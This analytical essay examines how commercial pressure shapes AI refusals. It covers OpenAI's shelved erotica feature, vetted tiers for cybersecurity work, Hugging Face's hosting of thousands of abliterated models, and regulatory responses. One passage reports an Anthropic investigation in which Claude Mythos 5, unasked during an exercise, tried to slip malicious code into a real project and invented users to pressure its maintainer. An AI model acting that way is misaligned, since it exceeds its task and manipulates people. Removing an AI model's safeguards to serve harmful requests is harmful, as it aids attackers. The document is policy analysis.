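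In August 2025, when Sam Altman was asked for a decision that was good for the world but not for winning the AI race, he mentioned that OpenAI hadn't put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. That month, the parents of a sixteen-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company made the chatbot more cautious.

On 14 October Altman announced that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's restrictions. He wrote that they had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no mental health problems, and that OpenAI now had better tools for protecting those who did. In December, once it could tell adults from minors, it would allow more, "like erotica for verified adults". After widespread criticism he added that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world" and would still prohibit things that harm other people.

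This is nearly the sequence the forecast describes. A company tightened its rules, users disliked the result, and the chief executive cited that as a reason to loosen the rules. Meanwhile, competitors were selling services that did what ChatGPT refused to do.

In December Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026 because the company wanted to improve the software that guesses a user's age. In March OpenAI postponed the launch again, saying it was concentrating on work that mattered to more of its users. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's outside advisers on well-being had opposed the plan, and that at one stage the age software mistook about 12% of minors for adults, which would have given them access to erotica. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely after staff and investors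 raised concerns.

OpenAI's explanation in March, that the product was a low priority, deserves some weight. A company shelving an embarrassing product has an obvious reason to say this, but OpenAI also knows how often its users ask for erotica and how many cancel after a refusal. If refusals had been driving away a large share of its subscribers, it would have had trouble postponing the product twice. The revenue was apparently too small or too uncertain to outweigh the risk of a lawsuit from the parents of one of those 120,000 teenagers.

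### Tiered access for verified customers

Refusals of cybersecurity requests annoy security firms and banks, which pay well for AI and which large developers want to keep as customers. These customers have legitimate reasons to make the same requests a criminal would. A developer that serves everyone the same model has to choose between meeting their needs and protecting the public. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently avoided this choice by setting weaker safeguards for customers they have vetted.

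In February 2026, OpenAI began refusing fewer cybersecurity requests from security professionals who verified their identity. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, in September, the public version refused advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI said it would widen access through Daybreak, a programme that gives vetted defenders less restrictive safeguards. Anthropic offers the same model under two names with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved organizations. The blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

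Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10,000 people ask a model for working attack code and 100 of them mean to use it on someone else's systems. If the developer refuses them all, it turns away 9,900 legitimate users, and if it answers them all, it helps 100 attackers. If it instead checks everyone, and the check passes 80% of the legitimate users and 5% of the attackers, it answers 7,920 legitimate users and five attackers.

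The other 1,980 legitimate users are still refused. In reality they would include freelancers, students, people who find bugs as a hobby and anyone unwilling to hand over an identity document. They are natural customers for Abliteration.ai, and so are the 95 attackers who failed the check. Verification removes the best-paying customers from the market for unrestricted models, and criminals make up a larger share of those who remain.

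How much that matters depends on the gap between hosted and open-weight models. As long as the strongest hosted models find vulnerabilities that an altered GLM-5.3 would miss, defenders who pass the check have an advantage over attackers who fail it. If open weights catch up within months, as they have been doing, verification mostly gives defenders a head start, which is still useful for patching software before somebody attacks it.

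Checking customers also protects only against dangers that come from the customer. Wright describes an internal investigation that Anthropic published on 23 October. During a simple cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found a code project run by real developers, tried to slip malicious code into it, and then invented users who pressed the project's maintainer to approve the change. Nobody had asked for this, and a verified customer could have been running the same exercise. Companies that weaken refusals for verified users therefore need other controls, such as limits on which systems the model can reach.

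Tiered access is a concession to demand, which partly supports the forecast. Professionals complained about refusals, rivals offered to serve them, and the developers began refusing them less. But the public still gets the refusals. The alignment tax has fallen for the customers it burdened most, though part of it remains in the checks they must go through.

### Which refusals companies give up

These companies only loosely follow a pattern of relaxing refusals on sex and politics while keeping them on weapons and hacking.

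| Content | Where companies gave way | Where they held or reversed | What checking the user would settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial political topics | xAI and OpenAI loosened in 2025 | xAI withdrew one instruction after Grok praised Hitler | Very little |
| Sexual fiction about adults | xAI and Venice allow it | OpenAI announced it, then shelved it; Character.AI blocks it | Whether the user is an adult |
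| Sexual images of real people | xAI, for a few weeks | xAI reversed under pressure from regulators | Nothing, since the person pictured has to consent |
| Attack code | Abliteration.ai sells it to anyone | OpenAI and Anthropic limit it to verified customers | Whether the user has a professional reason |
| Biological weapons | Abliteration.ai answered a question about a pathogen | OpenAI and Anthropic refuse | Something, but very few users have a good reason |
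| Child sexual abuse | None of these companies permits it | Abliteration.ai refuses even text | Nothing |

Political content is the clearest case of a large company giving way, and it was also the least risky place to do so. A blunt answer about immigration may offend people, but it rarely harms anyone in a way they can sue over. Many ordinary customers wanted the change, and so did the US government, which in July 2025 ordered federal agencies to buy only models it considered politically neutral. However much customers influenced the change, it differs somewhat from the loss of safety measures that Christiano was worried about.

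Far more people want adult fiction than attack code, yet OpenAI has done more for the people who want attack code. The number of would-be customers evidently isn't the only factor. Security customers are organizations that sign contracts, accept responsibility and can prove who they are. People who want erotic stories usually prefer not to prove anything about themselves, and the company has to identify the teenagers among hundreds of millions of accounts. Security work also looks good to the public, whereas erotica brings bad publicity even when everything works.

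Large developers would probably keep refusing to help with weapons under almost any competitive pressure, because few customers mind and a single disaster could destroy the company. These refusals are therefore weak evidence of how they would treat an expensive safety measure whose benefits were hard to see.

Smaller sellers reason differently. Abliteration.ai has a much smaller business to lose, and its entire market is requests that mainstream companies refuse. Its models refused less than Grok's or ChatGPT's ever have in the areas where large developers are strictest. It didn't have to train its own model because Z.ai had already trained one.

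## Rules against unrestricted models: Hugging Face, payment companies and lawmakers

Abliteration.ai could sell an altered GLM-5.3 because Z.ai had published the weights, and hobbyists can give similar models away because Hugging Face stores the files for free. Anyone who distributes an unrestricted model needs a website to host it, a payment company if they charge for it, and laws that permit it. Hosts, payment companies and lawmakers can therefore make it harder to meet the demand for models that refuse less.

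### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's content policy forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. This clause comes closest to covering uncensored chat models, but someone who removes a model's refusals has not necessarily designed it for either purpose.

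Another clause, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, requires people to take appropriate steps before uploading anything to minimize the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Read literally, the clause would forbid most uncensored chat models, because removing a model's refusals increases that risk. The altered Gemma 3 that Alice tested, for instance, wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms of service, files the clause among rules for Australian users, so it may apply only there. Hugging Face evidently doesn't read it literally, because it still hosts thousands of these models.

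Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), which explains the thinking behind the rules, calls consent a core value and says the company will encourage users and model authors to settle conflicts themselves, "intervening only when necessary". This suits a deepfake, because the person pictured can say that she never agreed to it. But if an uncensored chat model explains how to make a bomb, the approach works badly, because the people endangered don't know they are at risk and so can't complain.

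Hugging Face weighs each case separately and can delete a model, make it less visible, ask its owner to make it private, or require people to request access.

Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026. By 21 October, ConductAtlas had recorded no change to the policy, which was still dated 10 April 2025. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists Nvidia among the companies that favor open weights, so Nvidia may see no reason to tighten the rules, but it has far more to lose from a scandal than Hugging Face did.

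### One removal among thousands

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a report for the newsletter Transformer. That is about 0.2% of the models on the site. 10a Labs had found nearly twice as many by March, but it searched for 55 terms and counted repackaged copies.

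In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name ended in "abliterated for offensive cyber". Its creator, who uses the name Audnai, kept another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site and claimed it refused 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept some conditions before downloading it. Audnai also offered an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1, another Chinese model.

This looks like a rule about advertising, since Audnai could keep an abliterated model by leaving the attack out of its name. But Hugging Face didn't apply even that rule consistently. Stokel-Walker found a GLM-5.3 derivative from another account that was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its makers claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware and keyloggers, programs that secretly record what someone types. Hugging Face didn't answer when he asked why it had removed one such model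 and left others. It may have received a complaint only about the model it removed, and it may have made other removals that nobody reported.

Hugging Face deals more firmly with files that attack the person who downloads them. In May it disabled a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, a number the attackers had probably inflated. In November a researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on the site and found five that carried a hidden Windows program for controlling the victim's computer. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Hugging Face disabled those too, but one copy stayed available on Ollama. The attacker had labelled two of the five "uncensored", presumably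 because people who want such models are used to downloading files from strangers.

Malware is easier to define than a dangerous chatbot, which explains much of the difference. But malware also harms Hugging Face's own users, who would leave if the site weren't safe. The people an uncensored model might harm are mostly not Hugging Face users, so the company, like a model's developer, has little commercial motive to protect them.

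Hugging Face's policy plainly forbids sexual images of people without their consent, but the site has still hosted tools for making them, which suggests that vague wording isn't the main problem. In 2025 it removed some of the models that a reporter had sent it, left others up and didn't ban the uploaders, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A year later Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that the site also hosted tools for making fake nudes of members of Congress and a senior judge.

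AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes an audit of image-editing tools among Hugging Face's Spaces, small applications that people use in a browser. Of the requests that the researchers monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those tried to undress or otherwise sexualize someone. About 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3% of the Spaces showed any sign of checking their output. These figures cover only image editors. A Space runs online rather than on the user's own computer, so somebody could filter it much as OpenAI filters ChatGPT, without having to recall any weights.

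Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, on 30 July. Hassan (2026) asked, among other things, how people could notify the company that a tool on its site had produced intimate images of them. She asked for answers by 20 August but couldn't compel the company to give them.

### Civitai and its card processors

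Civitai, a site where hobbyists share image models, depended on card payments, unlike the people who upload free models to Hugging Face. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models that imitate real people. It deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. 404 Media got the list from Wagner and Cetinic, researchers who had studied pornography on the site. Civitai still allowed lawful pornography, and its card processor stopped serving the site that month despite the ban. Civitai turned to other forms of payment, including cryptocurrency.

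Customers had downloaded those models 15 million times, by Hawkins and colleagues' count, and Civitai had tolerated them for years. Payment companies got Civitai to drop them within a few weeks, which bad publicity had not done. Like xAI after the Grok scandal, Civitai stopped allowing sexual images of real people but still allowed those of imaginary adults.

About 5,000 of the deleted models, or one in ten, then turned up on Hugging Face. 404 Media asked the company whether and how it would moderate them and got no reply. Other copies may have gone to sites that the reporter didn't search, and many people had already downloaded the files they wanted. People can also replace a lost model quickly. The ban probably hindered people who browsed Civitai and clicked on whatever looked interesting the most, but no one seems to have measured how much use fell.

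Card companies can't put pressure on the hobbyists who post models on Hugging Face, because the hobbyists charge nothing. Card companies have more power over businesses that sell access, such as Abliteration.ai and Venice, although Venice already has its own cryptocurrency token. A payment processor worried about its reputation may object to lawful erotica as much as to abuse, and a novelist who writes erotica has no way to appeal.

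### Lawmakers

In late April 2026 NCITE, a counterterrorism research center in Nebraska that the Department of Homeland Security supports, demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. NPR reported that Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards he was frightened by how readily available such software was on "kind of the black market". But anyone could download it from Hugging Face, which listed over 6,000 abliterated models that spring, up from about 600 in 2024. Seizing the models as contraband would be the wrong remedy, because people publish them openly and, for the most part, legally.

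The demonstration doesn't seem to have led to a law. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI, but the models Stokel-Walker found were still online in November. In 2024, a federal review by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration had concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, although it recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act later.

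The laws that do exist concern mostly sexual images or large developers.

| Rule | Status in November 2026 | Does it reach someone who uploads an uncensored chat model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on providers of general-purpose models | Applying since August 2025 | Only if the alteration took roughly a third as much computing as the original training |
| EU ban on AI systems for making intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Applies from 2 December 2026 | Probably not |
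| EU Product Liability Directive, revised | Applies from 9 December 2026 | Probably not, if the model is free and noncommercial |
| UK ban on nudification tools | Passed, but not yet in force in June | No |
| US Take It Down Act | In force | No, it covers published images, not the software that made them |

The European Parliament gave its final approval to the ban on intimate imagery on 16 June. AI Forensics describes the ban as covering systems designed to make such images and systems that fail to take reasonable measures to prevent them. No other rule in the table makes the lack of a safeguard an offence in itself. An image editor without any filter could therefore break the law even if its maker never mentioned nudity. The ban applies to AI systems, which clearly include a Space that undresses people. It may not cover a bare file of weights, because the AI Act treats a model as one component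 of a system.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models barely cover safeguard removal. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that, under European Commission guidelines, people who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, which is judged largely by the computing used. Fine-tuning away Llama 2-Chat's refusals took a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the model, and Heretic removes refusals without any training. Regulators chose this measure to spare small firms that adapt a model to their own work, but it also exempts people who remove refusals.

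Under the EU's product liability directive, someone who sells a modified model could be liable if it injures a customer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which would probably cover most hobbyists on Hugging Face.

### Would restricting open weights help?

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions are misdirected. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards from hosted models just as cheaply, as Qi and colleagues showed with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Restrictions in one country also wouldn't stop releases elsewhere. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 despite American limits on selling advanced chips to China. People who can't get a model legitimately may use one secretly. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organization had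 prohibited.

Restricting open weights would mainly hurt countries that can't train a strong model themselves. Only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and 30 of those offer the processors AI needs. A government elsewhere can download a small open model and adapt it to a local language. Without open weights, it would have to send its citizens' data to a foreign company.

Hugging Face's own experience supports the case for openness. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, its security team tried to analyze more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions with hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, which it ran on the company's own computers, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, said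 at a conference in Helsinki that the company could also quickly retrain an open model for the purpose. He accepted that the same qualities of open models help attackers, according to ETN's Finnish report of the talk, *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

These are good reasons to let developers publish weights, but weaker reasons for a host to distribute copies without safeguards. A ministry that wants a chatbot in its own language can use the original Qwen and doesn't need an abliterated version, and none of the accounts of the July investigation mentions an abliterated model. The comparison with GPT-3.5 also leaves out that OpenAI can shut down a bad copy, which a developer of open weights can't do.

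Gomes prefers hardware controls, with chips that can prove what they have been running. This might detect a large secret training run. To detect someone using Heretic for ten minutes, the same system would have to monitor ordinary home computers, including old ones without the new chips. Gomes acknowledges that older hardware and civil liberties pose problems for the proposal.

People who want more duties on developers point out that nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the absence of a catastrophe so far proves little, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. At present, a company can release a model after hardly any testing, even if another company would consider it too dangerous to release. Özcan and colleagues would allow open release only when there is credible evidence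 that the developer can mitigate the risks. The risks have grown since then. In September 2026, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* develops this idea into a scheme of tiered access. Small teaching models would stay open to everyone, stronger models would be available to registered users, and vetted organizations would use the strongest through a controlled service. Independent bodies would assign each model to a tier, partly by checking whether its safeguards survive deliberate fine-tuning. Like OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, this check would cover the modified model an attacker would actually use. A model with removable safeguards would get the narrowest access its tier allows or move up to a more restricted tier. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried survived every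 attack, so the scheme, applied strictly, would end open release for most capable models. It would also need the cooperation of Chinese developers. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3 for safety testing, but then published it.

Duties on hosts would be less drastic, and takedowns give some idea of the effect such duties could have. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing ready-made models to everyone is different. The popularity of models that Ollama makes easy to install supports his point. Models that are harder to find should attract fewer casual users.

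In Sokhansanj's count, twenty accounts received 86% of the downloads of uncensored models, so a host could disrupt most of the supply at first by removing them. Their owners could reopen elsewhere, though, and people restored Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Hugging Face after Runway deleted it. NPR reported that Weidmann was also working to keep Heretic available in case platforms took down abliterated models. Anyone with a suitable computer could then use it to make a replacement in minutes, so takedowns would mainly deter casual users.

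They would also remove models that people use for lawful fiction, security work or questions about the Cultural Revolution. 何 (2026) reports Weidmann's claim that most demand for these models comes from legitimate research in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese account of the Transformer report. But Lin and colleagues found that the most common specific purposes in the makers' labels were sexual, which suggests otherwise. Much of that use is lawful too, but it makes a weaker case for free distribution than research would. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thought the benefits didn't justify the risks.

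Andrew Arditi, whose research on refusals led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He wants a middle course, in which people can customize models without removing nearly all their limits. Hugging Face could move towards this by hiding the most dangerous altered models from its search results or by giving them only to people who prove who they are. To download Audnai's remaining GLM-5.3, users only have to accept some conditions. Even with strict identity checks, someone who passed could post a repackaged copy elsewhere, where Hugging Face's checks would not apply.
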